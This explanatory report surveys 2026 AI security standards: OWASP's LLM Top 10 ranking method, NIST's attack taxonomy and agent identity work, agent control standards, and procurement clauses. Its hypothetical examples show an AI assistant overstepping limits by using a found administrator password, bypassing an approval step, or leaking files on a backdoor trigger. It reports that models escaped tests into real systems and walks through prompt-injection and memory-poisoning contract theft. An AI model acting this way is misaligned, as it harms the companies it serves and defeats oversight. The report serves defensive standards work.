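OWASP's older AI list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, first appeared in 2023 and covers software built on large language models. Volunteers ranked the first edition's entries by judgement because few attacks had happened yet. The OWASP GenAI Security Project also counted incidents for the third edition, which its *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) dates to 3 August.

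The team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that automated classifiers read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The other 14% were left out. The final ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to the practitioners' vote and one quarter to the incident data. The project leaders said that a single noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but that a 25% weight was enough to move an entry when the data and the vote differed widely.

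The top two entries, prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, kept their places. Excessive agency, giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth to third. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, notes that OWASP added little to the text of this entry and concludes that a known danger had begun to do real damage as agents spread. Unbounded consumption, in which an attacker or a runaway agent uses up a company's computing budget, climbed furthest, from tenth to sixth. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes that change to practitioners' votes.

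Misinformation moved from ninth to seventh because of the recorded incidents. It ranked low in the vote but high in the incident record, a gap that Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes as the widest on the list. OWASP's explanation is that a wrong answer now often leads to a wrong action. For example, a coding assistant could invent a critical flaw and file an urgent report about it, and an engineer could lose hours of work as a result. Mend.io adds that security people tend to think about attackers, but this kind of failure can happen without one.

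Prompt injection shows the opposite pattern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten if risks were ranked by incidents alone. Voters ranked it first, and it is first in the final list.

This result cannot come from a simple average of ranks. Invicti calls sensitive information disclosure the one entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agree. If it came second in both, its weighted average rank would be 2. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, which gives

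0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

Sensitive information disclosure would have taken first place. OWASP must therefore have combined some kind of score, so that a large lead in the vote counted for more than a small one, or adjusted the order afterwards. If each risk could get up to 100 points from the vote and up to 100 from incidents, prompt injection with 100 and 5 would score about 76, and sensitive information disclosure with 70 and 70 would score 70. With 80 points from the vote instead, sensitive information disclosure would win with 77.5. How votes and incidents are converted into scores can therefore matter as much as the 75–25 split.

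### Why prompt injection has so few incidents

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", arguing that security teams put so much effort into stopping prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, since people may attack a well-guarded target often but rarely succeed. But other causes would produce the same low count.

The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed and the share of successes that someone records. The public count is only the product of the three. These invented figures all give the same total:

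| Situation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Share of successes recorded | Incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 50 |
| Few attacks | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Poor records | 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 50 |

The records may well be poor. A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, but the contract theft exploits how one company set up its assistant, so it might never get an entry. The company may also fail to find the white text, or choose not to disclose it. MIT, which classifies reports from the public AI Incident Database, warns that reporting is voluntary and the sample is somewhat biased. By contrast, a customer or journalist can easily notice a chatbot's false answer, which may help explain why misinformation ranked so high.

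Classification could also lower the count. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), the Taiwanese practitioner Eric describes a diagram in the new edition that sorts the ten risks into ways into a system, amplifiers that make an attack worse, and final impacts, so several risks can apply to one event. The stolen contract begins with prompt injection, excessive agency makes it worse, and the result is a disclosure of sensitive information. If a classifier gives each incident one label based on the result, a successful prompt injection is counted under the risk it led to instead.

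Another OWASP document, the project's June report on agents, suggests that this may be happening. The report draws on published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports, and Help Net Security covers it in *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Both findings could be true if agents account for few of the 6,639 incidents, or if the two teams labelled incidents differently.

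The word "incident" is also used broadly. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes published vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks. It also has an entry for each type of test in two popular scanning tools. In June 2026 it held 7,725 entries, close to OWASP's 7,714, but there is no evidence that the two collections are the same. Unlike in a single-label scheme, an entry can have several OWASP codes.

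OWASP also treats the evidence unevenly in its explanation. It raised misinformation's rank because of a high incident count, but took a low count for prompt injection as a sign of good defences. If both high and low counts can support a high rank, the incident data cannot show that voters overrate a risk. The vote may not be an independent measure either, because prompt injection has led every edition of the list and people who learned the subject from earlier editions are likely to put it first again.

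Better data could distinguish between the explanations. Logs from mail filters and agent platforms would help estimate the number of attempts. Testers could plant harmless instructions in working systems and measure how many the agents obey. Researchers could compare companies' confidential incident files with the public databases to see what share of incidents the databases include. If the defence effect is real, companies with weak defences should suffer more successful injections per agent than similar companies with strong ones. Two people could also relabel a random sample of the 6,639 incidents by hand, recording cause and result separately.

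For most categories in the 2021 edition of its web list, OWASP used the share of tested applications that had at least one flaw of each type. Because that figure is a proportion, rare attacks and rare reports do not distort it in the same way. OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from such data and two from a survey, nearly the reverse of the weighting in the AI list.

None of this shows that prompt injection deserves a lower rank. David C's argument that it may never be completely fixed depends on how language models work, not on incident counts. OWASP's main advice matches David C's: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

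### What LLM07 means this year

OWASP numbers the entries by rank, so a change in rank also changes the code.

| Code | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
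| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
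| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Only LLM01 has kept its meaning through all three editions, and eight of the ten codes changed meaning between 2025 and 2026. Suppose the company's contract for its office assistant requires the supplier to "address LLM07". The supplier would have to secure the assistant's plugins under the 2023 list, protect its standing instructions under the 2025 list, and reduce its false answers under the 2026 list. These jobs would probably go to different teams. If the contract also required the current edition, as PCI DSS once did with OWASP's guide, the supplier's duty would have changed in August 2026 without anyone amending the contract.

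OWASP attaches a year to each code, as in LLM07:2025, which identifies the edition. People often drop the year, and old editions stay in use. In October 2026, *Guide to the OWASP LLM Top 10* (Simpson, 2026) still listed model theft, which has had no entry of its own since the 2023 edition. A CrowdStrike guide online in September explained the 2023 list entry by entry. Cyber Security News covered the 2026 edition but gave misinformation the code LLM08 and unbounded consumption LLM10. Eric found that OWASP's main page for the list still called the 2025 edition the latest on 12 August, while another page on the site offered the 2026 edition for download.

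The agent list has the same problem because each of its entries cites related entries in the 2025 LLM list by number. Eight months after the agent list was published, most of those numbers pointed to different risks in the current LLM list. LLM06, for example, was excessive agency in the 2025 list and is unbounded consumption in the new one.

In the 2026 edition, OWASP moved its references to nine outside frameworks into one appendix that states which version of each it used, which protects readers when those frameworks change. To protect people who cite its own lists from changes in them, OWASP would need permanent codes that are separate from the ranking. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, CWE, and *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* both use such codes, and the latter keeps a file that redirects old numbers when its editors merge two entries. OSI's layer numbers have lasted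 partly because nobody re-ranked the layers.

### The risk in eleventh place

A list of ten risks leaves out the eleventh, even if it is almost as serious as the tenth. The eleventh risk gets no code, no place in OWASP's table of outside frameworks and no row in a vendor's list of the risks it covers. A security team that knows about the risk may still find it harder to get funding to address it, because the team cannot point to an entry on the list.

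At least one risk category with more recorded incidents than prompt injection, the top-ranked risk, is missing from the published list. Prompt injection came eleventh or lower when ranked by incidents alone, so at least ten categories had more recorded cases. The list has ten entries including prompt injection, which leaves room for only nine of those categories.

OWASP can keep covering a risk by merging it into a broader entry. In 2025 it merged model theft into unbounded consumption, because an attacker can copy a model by sending it very many queries. In 2026 it widened prompt injection to include instructions hidden in images and audio. It also expanded system prompt leakage into hidden context exposure, which covers tool descriptions and retrieved documents as well. Citadelo, a security testing company, counted 122 pages in the new edition, up from 46, though the number of entries stayed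 the same.

Merging keeps the advice available but makes each label less precise. One OWASP label can cover attacks that need different defences, so a vendor whose product stops only some of them can still claim that it covers the whole category. Information was also lost when improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth while OWASP widened its scope. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP security project, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because everything above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safer.

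OWASP also covers more risks by publishing more lists. In 2026 it defined where each of its two AI lists applies. The LLM list covers models that are components of an application, and the agent list applies once the model can call tools, remember past sessions and affect other systems. Invicti reports that OWASP considers neither list complete alone. OWASP also has separate top tens for MCP and for the add-on "skills" that agents load.

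The office assistant falls under both lists, so its owner needs both. One list has an entry for excessive agency, while the other divides similar problems between tool misuse and privilege abuse. Mend.io suggests starting from the system instead, by asking whether each AI component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. With these questions, the owner can identify the sending tool and the saved notes as sources of risk, regardless of the codes the lists use that year.

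### A standard for controlling agents

On 2 September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received a different kind of document, the Agent Control Standard (ACS), as a donation. The standard specifies a way to enforce rules on agents while they run. According to the project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it defines how agent platforms expose "hooks", points where other software can inspect or stop an action, and how safety policies work through these hooks. A company could then write a policy once and use it with agents from several vendors.

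The draft specification calls the software that applies the policy a guardian agent. It also covers a common format for logs and an up-to-date inventory of each agent's components. For the office assistant, the platform would call the guardian before each tool call. The guardian could block an attachment to an unknown address if the assistant had read outside mail earlier in the session. That would stop the contract theft, provided the platform reports where the text came from and the company writes the rule.

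Microsoft makes the same case for rules that take earlier steps into account, in support of its own Agent Control Specification. A credential for posting to the messaging service Slack may be safe until the agent reads a confidential document, and a traditional permission check cannot detect the difference. Microsoft's specification is separate from the OWASP document with the same initials, so a buyer who asks for "ACS support" will need to say which one they mean.

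A control standard is easier to check than a list of risks because an assessor can trigger a forbidden action and see whether the guardian blocks it. The standard launched in May 2026 and is meant to translate regulatory requirements into technical controls that security teams can verify, according to the announcement published by CIO Influence. However, the hooks are useful only on platforms that provide them.

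Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that adding more checkpoints will solve the problem. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it anew each time it runs, and that limiting agents also makes them less able to find and repair their own security flaws. Maccherone wants systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. The OWASP standard's logging could help with that, but in the contract theft, the system would learn from the failure only after losing the contract.

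## NIST's attack taxonomy and its work on agent standards

NIST's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, does not rank attacks, so its codes can keep their meaning when an attack becomes more or less common, whereas OWASP's codes change meaning when volunteers rank the risks again. NIST is also working on identities for agents, lists of controls for AI systems, and what companies should do after an agent causes damage. All of this guidance is voluntary for companies, but NIST wants people who write other standards to build on the taxonomy.

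### How the taxonomy sorts an attack

Hamin and five co-authors published the latest finished edition of NIST's attack taxonomy in March 2025. They sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They distinguish predictive AI, such as a spam filter that labels messages, from generative AI, which produces text or other content.

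The taxonomy bases attackers' goals on three traditional kinds of security violation. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes it do what the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts restricted information. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone gets around the developer's protections against harmful uses. An attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the model, in a white-box attack, to almost nothing, in a black-box attack. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case.

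The contract theft could also happen more slowly. The stranger uses the hidden line in the mail to tell the office assistant to save a note that the company now keeps copies of all contracts at an outside address. The next day, an employee asks the assistant to send a contract to the legal department. The software loads the note into the prompt, and the assistant also sends a copy to the thief.

| Question | Main options in the 2025 edition | Answer for this attack |
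|---|---|---|
| What type of system is it? | Predictive or generative | Generative |
| When does the attack happen? | During training or after deployment | After deployment |
| What is the goal? | To violate availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse the system | Privacy, because a contract leaks, and integrity, because the assistant no longer follows the employee's request |
| What can the attacker do? | For example, change training data, change the model or send it queries | Plant text that the assistant will read |
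| What does the attacker know? | Everything, something or almost nothing about the model | Almost nothing |

The stage of this attack is less clear than the table suggests. The thief's note changes how the assistant behaves later, much as corrupted training data would, and OWASP calls this kind of attack memory poisoning. Hamin et al. use "data poisoning" for attacks on training data, but nobody retrains the model here. A supplier whose contract requires it to "prevent data poisoning" could therefore check its training data carefully and leave the assistant's notes unprotected.

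The index in the 2025 edition gives each attack a code. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy with one code, NISTAML.015, so an auditor who cites it identifies the attacker's method but not the harm. Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has three codes, for availability, integrity and attacks through suppliers, and citing one of them does identify the harm or the route. The index has 20 entries for attacks on generative AI but only 13 codes, so anyone who wants to count attacks by goal has to record the goal separately.

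The slower theft could also fall under NISTAML.039, "Compromising connected resources". But no entry mentions an agent's memory, tools or permissions, which the company would need to change.

The taxonomy does not cover some thefts with the same result. Hamin et al. leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so there would be no code for an attack in which an intruder broke into the assistant's server and edited the notes directly. They also exclude failures without an attacker. If the assistant confused two addresses and sent the contract to a stranger, the company would have to classify the error another way.

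### From chatbots to agents

NIST has revised the taxonomy as companies have found new uses for AI. It published an edition in January 2024, and for the 2025 edition it restructured the material on generative AI and added the index. The 2025 edition's section on the security of agents takes up less than a page.

The draft of 9 November 2026 concentrates on agents. NIST has kept the main index, added a second one for attacks on agents, and changed the document's number from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. Hamin and four co-authors keep the earlier description of the basic scheme but replace "AI" with "SI". The comment period runs until 18 December 2026, and NIST may change the new entries afterwards, so a company that cites one in a contract now should name the draft as well as the entry.

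The taxonomy's 2025 edition states that it creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. But Vassilev, its lead author, said in a presentation that the index "facilitates adoption of the standard" and helps companies build products that check compliance. Both statements can be true, since buyers and vendors can turn a voluntary list into a checklist, as the payment card industry did with OWASP's list.

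A checklist also needs reliable codes. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the page where the taxonomy's index begins and left the correction for a future update. A vendor that had already copied the index into a product would have to see that report to learn of the error.

Citations of the taxonomy show that people know about it, but not that it has changed many requirements. NIST's request for information about agent security, in the Federal Register, cites the 2025 edition as a resource on adversarial machine learning "generally". For the danger specific to agents, which it calls "agent hijacking", the request cites other NIST research. That term is not in the 2025 edition's index. ETSI cites the 2023 edition only as background that companies do not have to read. A national contact point added an entry for Hamin et al.'s taxonomy to the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies in May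 2026.

Even NIST staff do not always start from the taxonomy. For a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) listed seven existing resources for participants to look at, including MITRE's ATLAS but not NIST's own attack taxonomy. Its examples of attacks, such as data poisoning and membership inference, match terms in the taxonomy, but these terms are common throughout the research field, so the match does not show where Raunak and Cihon got them.

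### Why no list of attacks is complete

Hamin and the other authors do not claim that their list is exhaustive, and they promise to update it. They also point out that nobody has mathematical proofs of security for widely used machine-learning methods, though cryptographers have such proofs for some of their methods. Developers adopt many defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

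On 9 June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of the mathematician Kurt Gödel to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and that a machine could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom does not solve the problem, because the larger set also leaves some true statements unprovable. By analogy, a developer can add a safeguard for each newly found attack and still not have a set that covers every attack.

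In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus without making mistakes. The same reasoning applies to any tool that checks programs before an agent runs them.

Suppose a checker can correctly report whether any program will do harm. An attacker writes a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. If the checker reports "harmful", the program does nothing. If it reports "harmless", the program deletes the company's files. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

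This argument assumes that the checker can take any program as input, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake in either direction. It also assumes that the attacker has a copy of the checker and that the checker doesn't change after being copied. Without these assumptions, the conclusion can fail. For example, a checker that may reject harmless programs can be perfectly safe by rejecting everything. And if the company lets its agent run only five programs that engineers have examined, the attacker's program never runs.

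Cohen's proof also doesn't show how often a checker would fail in practice. It shows that at least one program will fool any given checker, but that program might be hard to find or useless to a thief. A proof of this type therefore gives reason to expect gaps of unknown size.

If an attack taxonomy becomes a requirement, an assessor can test the office assistant against every code in NIST's index, but passing shows only that the assistant resisted the known attacks the assessor tried. The index also goes out of date between editions: 14 months passed between the first two, and another 20 before the November draft. By contrast, ordinary software can enforce a list of permitted actions by refusing everything else. If the assistant may send files only to addresses the company has approved, the thief receives nothing at an unapproved address, even if the injection has no code in the index. The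 thief could still try to misuse an approved address, so the company would have to monitor those too.

### Starting with identity

Much of NIST's other work on agents concerns permissions. In February 2026, NIST announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and American participation in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols for agents, and research agent security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work, so it contains no requirements for companies to meet.

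NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began the identity work in the same month with a concept paper. It proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to software and AI agents, and invited comments until April. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a blog post published on 27 August, argued for a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which Fisher co-wrote, followed on 27 October as the second post in a series on identity, authentication and authorisation. Blog posts can inform a later standard, but an assessor cannot check a product against them as they could against ETSI's provisions.

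The three terms in the series refer to different functions. Identity gives the office assistant its own name, separate from the employee's. Authentication proves to the mail server that a request comes from the assistant. Authorisation determines what the assistant may do, such as read mail but not delete it.

Standards for these jobs are mature. OAuth 2.0, which the IETF published in 2012, lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The employee logs in and approves the access, and a login service gives the program a token, a piece of data that works as a temporary pass. The token can expire after an hour and cover only certain actions. The mail server checks it with every request.

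If the office assistant has its own identity, the company can tell from the logs whether an employee or the assistant sent a message, and can cancel the assistant's access without locking the employee out. The supplier's scheduling agent can also use its own identity to prove which company it works for. Without separate identities, least privilege is hard to apply because the assistant has the same access as the person whose login it uses.

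Identifying the assistant would not by itself stop the contract theft, because the assistant's token would be valid. The mail server can verify which program made the request, but it cannot detect that a stranger's text influenced the request. This is another instance of the confused deputy problem.

Narrower authorisation could help. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the login service issues a token for that task alone, which allows the assistant to read mail and nothing else. The hidden line still reaches the model, and the model still sends a request to search for the supplier contract, but the file server rejects it. The software has to choose the permissions before the model reads any mail, because if the model can request more later, the stranger's text can cause it to do so.

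Permissions can't be restricted as much for other tasks. Answering customers' questions from the company's files requires the same permissions as the theft, so the company would need a finer rule about which files can be sent to which addresses. Someone would have to write that rule before OAuth could carry it in a token.

Starting with identity is sensible because many other controls depend on it. The danger is that buyers will ask only for what the available standards cover. The Technology Policy Institute found that respondents to NIST's request most often asked for agent identities with limited credentials together with monitoring that can undo an agent's actions, human oversight that increases with the risk, and standard ways to evaluate agents. A buyer can demand OAuth today and test for it, but it is much harder to write a test for whether an agent obeys text it should ignore. A product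 could therefore meet every identity requirement in a contract without anyone having tested for the weakness that the thief used.

### Adapting an existing list of controls

NIST has a catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, which US agencies use for their information systems. In August 2025 it proposed five overlays for AI. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue for a particular use, explains how to apply them and adds to them where necessary. Two of the five are for agents, one for single agents and one for several agents working together. The other three cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI and AI developers.

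An overlay could make a general control specific enough to check. For example, control AC-6 in the catalogue requires least privilege. An overlay for single agents might apply it to each tool separately and require the company to record why the office assistant needs to send attachments. An assessor could then ask for that record, as with ETSI's provision on permissions.

The overlays for agents were still in preparation in March 2026, when an overlay or profile for agents was among respondents' most repeated requests to NIST. Respondents wanted one because companies that already use the catalogue could extend their existing assessments instead of starting again with a separate framework for AI.

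The first of the incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 lists ten technical measures. Nine of them refer to existing guidance, mostly through codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The exception is to give agents instructions that clearly identify the scope of their task and any limits on it. Older security guidance had little need for such a measure because ordinary software does not read instructions about what it is allowed to do.

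Some of the references are also rather loose. One measure is to look for channels through which an agent could copy its own model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The agencies attach general codes for assessing risks and protecting networks to this measure. A company could satisfy both codes for its ordinary systems without considering that an agent might copy its weights, so the overlays would be more useful if they described this risk directly.

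### Misbehaving agents and hijacked ones

The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the practices followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped from tests and broke into real systems.

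Their central term is the control incident, in which an agent breaks the operator's rules or limits through significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The term excludes actions caused by prompt injection or by a deliberately planted backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.

They contrast control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the incident, with the existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server without instructions causes both kinds of incident, but one that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine in a factory may cause only a control incident.

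Earlier schemes used different categories. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, presented its 2021 white paper's division of incidents into intentional ones, such as data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions and user error. In May 2026 Raunak and Cihon proposed one category for attacks on AI, including prompt injection, and another for harm from its misuse or malfunction, including criminals' use of a model to plan an attack. Under the October definition, an agent that follows a criminal operator's orders has not caused a control incident, however much harm it does.

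Raunak and Cihon planned a separate workstream for each category. They proposed updating existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and writing new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Separating hijacked agents from misbehaving ones also helps a company choose the right response. After a hijacking, the company needs to find the attacker's text, block its source and check which other systems received it. If an agent misbehaves without an attacker, the cause may be in its training or instructions. Every other copy of the agent could then do the same thing, and blocking a sender would not help.

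The boundary is hard to apply when an action has more than one cause, or when the investigator does not know who wrote a piece of text. The office assistant could produce several such cases.

| What happens | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| A supplier's automatic mail asks every recipient to reply with a copy of the current contract. The assistant does so, against company policy. | The supplier is neither the operator nor an adversary, so the action seems to be uninstructed. Technically, the assistant made the same mistake as in a prompt injection. |
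| A thief's hidden line asks for a contract, but the file is locked. The assistant finds an administrator's password in an old mail and uses it. | The thief directed the theft but not the use of the password. |
| An employee tells the assistant to finish a job whatever it takes, and the assistant bypasses an approval step. | The employee gave it the goal but did not choose the method. |
| The supplier's scheduling agent malfunctions and tells the assistant to cancel a week of meetings. | The instruction came from outside, but it is unclear whether a faulty agent counts as an adversarial source. |
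| The assistant leaks files whenever a certain phrase appears in a mail. | If someone planted the trigger, the leak was instructed. If the trigger arose by accident in training, it was not. |

The agencies' wording helps with classifying the stolen password. They write that actions resulting from an injection are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which allows for a control incident to happen during an attack. An investigator could classify the theft as a cybersecurity incident and the use of the password as a control incident. The supplier's mail is harder to classify because its category depends on the sender's intentions. If the supplier later turned out to be collecting contracts for a competitor, the event would change category even though the assistant's behaviour was the same.

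How incidents are categorized affects any attempt to count them. A regulator would miss a rise in successful prompt injections if it collected only control incidents, and would miss agents that break rules by themselves if it collected only attacks. Companies could reduce this problem by recording whose text led to each harmful action, which agent took it, what permission the agent used and what the action damaged. Analysts could then reclassify old records if the definition changed.

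NIST's planned work covers both misbehaving and hijacked agents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November about the report on the May workshop, lists plans for collecting evidence, sharing information and clarifying who is responsible among developers, deployers and users. NIST also intends to update SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incidents. Until then, a company with a misbehaving agent can use ten practices written for that situation, while one with a hijacked agent has to rely mostly on the existing general guide.

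## Control lists in contracts and audits

NIST's code for indirect prompt injection identifies the attack but does not specify how a supplier should defend against it. To write protection into a contract, a company needs a control, a question for the supplier and a way to check the answer. The Cloud Security Alliance, which published MAESTRO, provides all three in its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) and the assurance programme based on it.

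### The AI Controls Matrix

The alliance released the matrix in July 2025 as an extension of its older list for cloud services. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the current version, which has 247 controls in 18 domains. Seventeen domains come from the cloud list, although the alliance has added AI controls to some of them. The eighteenth, model security, has 13 controls for risks such as poisoned models and stolen weights.

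The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) also assigns controls to five roles. For the office assistant, the developer of the language model is the model provider, and the firm that sells the finished assistant is the application provider. A third firm may supply the platform that connects models to other systems, a fourth may run the servers, and the company that buys the assistant is the AI customer. Each role has its own auditing guidelines, so a supplier cannot easily refer a question about permissions to the company that trained the model.

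Suppliers assess themselves by answering 320 questions. A supplier that submits its answers to the alliance's public registry reaches Level 1 of the programme, STAR for AI. Level 2 requires an audit by an outside body. A buyer can ask for "Level 2" as agencies once asked for C2, a rating based on what a system could do. The STAR levels are instead based on who did the checking.

### From prompt injection to an auditor's file

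If the buyer is worried about the contract theft, which OWASP would call agent goal hijack, two controls are most relevant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) gives their wording and the evidence an auditor should look for. The supplier's answers below are invented.

| | AIS-11, agent boundaries | AIS-15, prompt differentiation |
|---|---|---|
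| Control | "Establish security boundaries for agents" | Mechanisms must let the model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from the system's own instructions |
| Supplier's answer | "Yes. The assistant can call only three approved tools." | "Yes. We put tags around all outside text." |
| Documents to inspect | An approved list of the agent's roles, tools and permitted actions; logs of unauthorised actions | Designs showing how the software assembles prompts; an inventory of AI features |
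| Technical checks | Whether something such as a container or a filter enforces the list; whether sensitive actions need confirmation | Attempts to break the separation, for example by putting text that looks like an instruction into a data field |

The supplier could satisfy most of AIS-11 and still allow the theft, which uses only approved tools. An auditor checking confirmations could find the problem if they regard sending an attachment as a sensitive action.

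AIS-15 describes the missing protection more precisely, but if David C is right, no language model can fully provide it. Tags mark the stranger's text as data, but they don't prevent the model from following instructions in it. The auditor's own tests are therefore better evidence than the design documents. Most of these tests cover text that a user types, but to reproduce the theft, an auditor has to send the assistant a hostile email.

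Under the guidelines, auditors should evaluate how well the separation works, but there is no maximum success rate for attacks. The number of test attempts therefore matters, since an attack that rarely works can still succeed if a thief sends a new email every day. Suppose an injection succeeds once in 50 tries, and each try is independent. An auditor who makes 20 attempts has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of seeing no success. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs 149 attempts. Either number would satisfy a contract that requires only "evidence of testing".

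### The Pentagon's new procurement rules

Congress has told the Pentagon to write AI security into its purchasing. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Three sections of the act are relevant here.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Section 1512 requires the department to adopt a security policy for all the AI systems it uses. The policy must address risks such as counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access, and must extend or add to existing cybersecurity frameworks. The terms for these risks are common throughout the field, so they do not link the policy to any one taxonomy. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it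 into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives the deadline as 180 days, which ran out on 16 June 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, a report on threats and security measures was due by 31 August.

Section 1513 calls for a framework of physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI that the department buys. AGORA notes that the department must weigh the costs of those requirements against their benefits. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) adds that the framework must then go into the department's purchasing regulations and its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which contractors must show that they meet a set of security requirements, in some cases through an outside assessment. The section places its duties on the department, so suppliers are bound only once the framework is in those regulations and in their own contracts. A company that failed to meet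 the requirements could then lose defence work.

Section 1533 covers model assessment. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that a Pentagon team, due to be in place by June 2026, has until June 2027 to complete an assessment framework, which must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. The department will therefore have one document on securing AI products and another on testing models, and a supplier may have to satisfy both.

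### A contract clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many US agencies buy through, already has a clause in force. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general. GSA narrowed the June draft to the protection of data in large language model systems.

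The final clause, numbered 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists "agentic system" among the products covered. The clause applies when language-model functions are a material part of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. An agency that bought the office assistant would probably have to include the clause in the contract.

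The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. It must give notice within seven days of a material change, such as one that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. As evidence of compliance, the contractor shows that it has passed the terms on to subcontractors, collects their attestations and keeps records of its own due diligence. Most of this evidence is paperwork showing that somebody promised protection, which doesn't establish that an injected instruction would fail.

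Under the clause, the government can also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". Will reports that the government may suspend use of a model at any time. The clause does not name resistance to prompt injection, although an agency could test for it under "safety" or as one of the other factors. GSA's categories come largely from political disputes about what chatbots say. An earlier draft banned "partisan or ideological judgments", and GSA replaced most of that language after commenters objected.

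According to the Wiley alert, the clause defines an open-source component consistently with an existing control catalogue, NIST's SP 800-53. The catalogue's influence here is documented but narrow, because the definition helps determine which rules on foreign control a contractor must pass on to subcontractors and does not govern what an agent may do.

### Auditors without a standard

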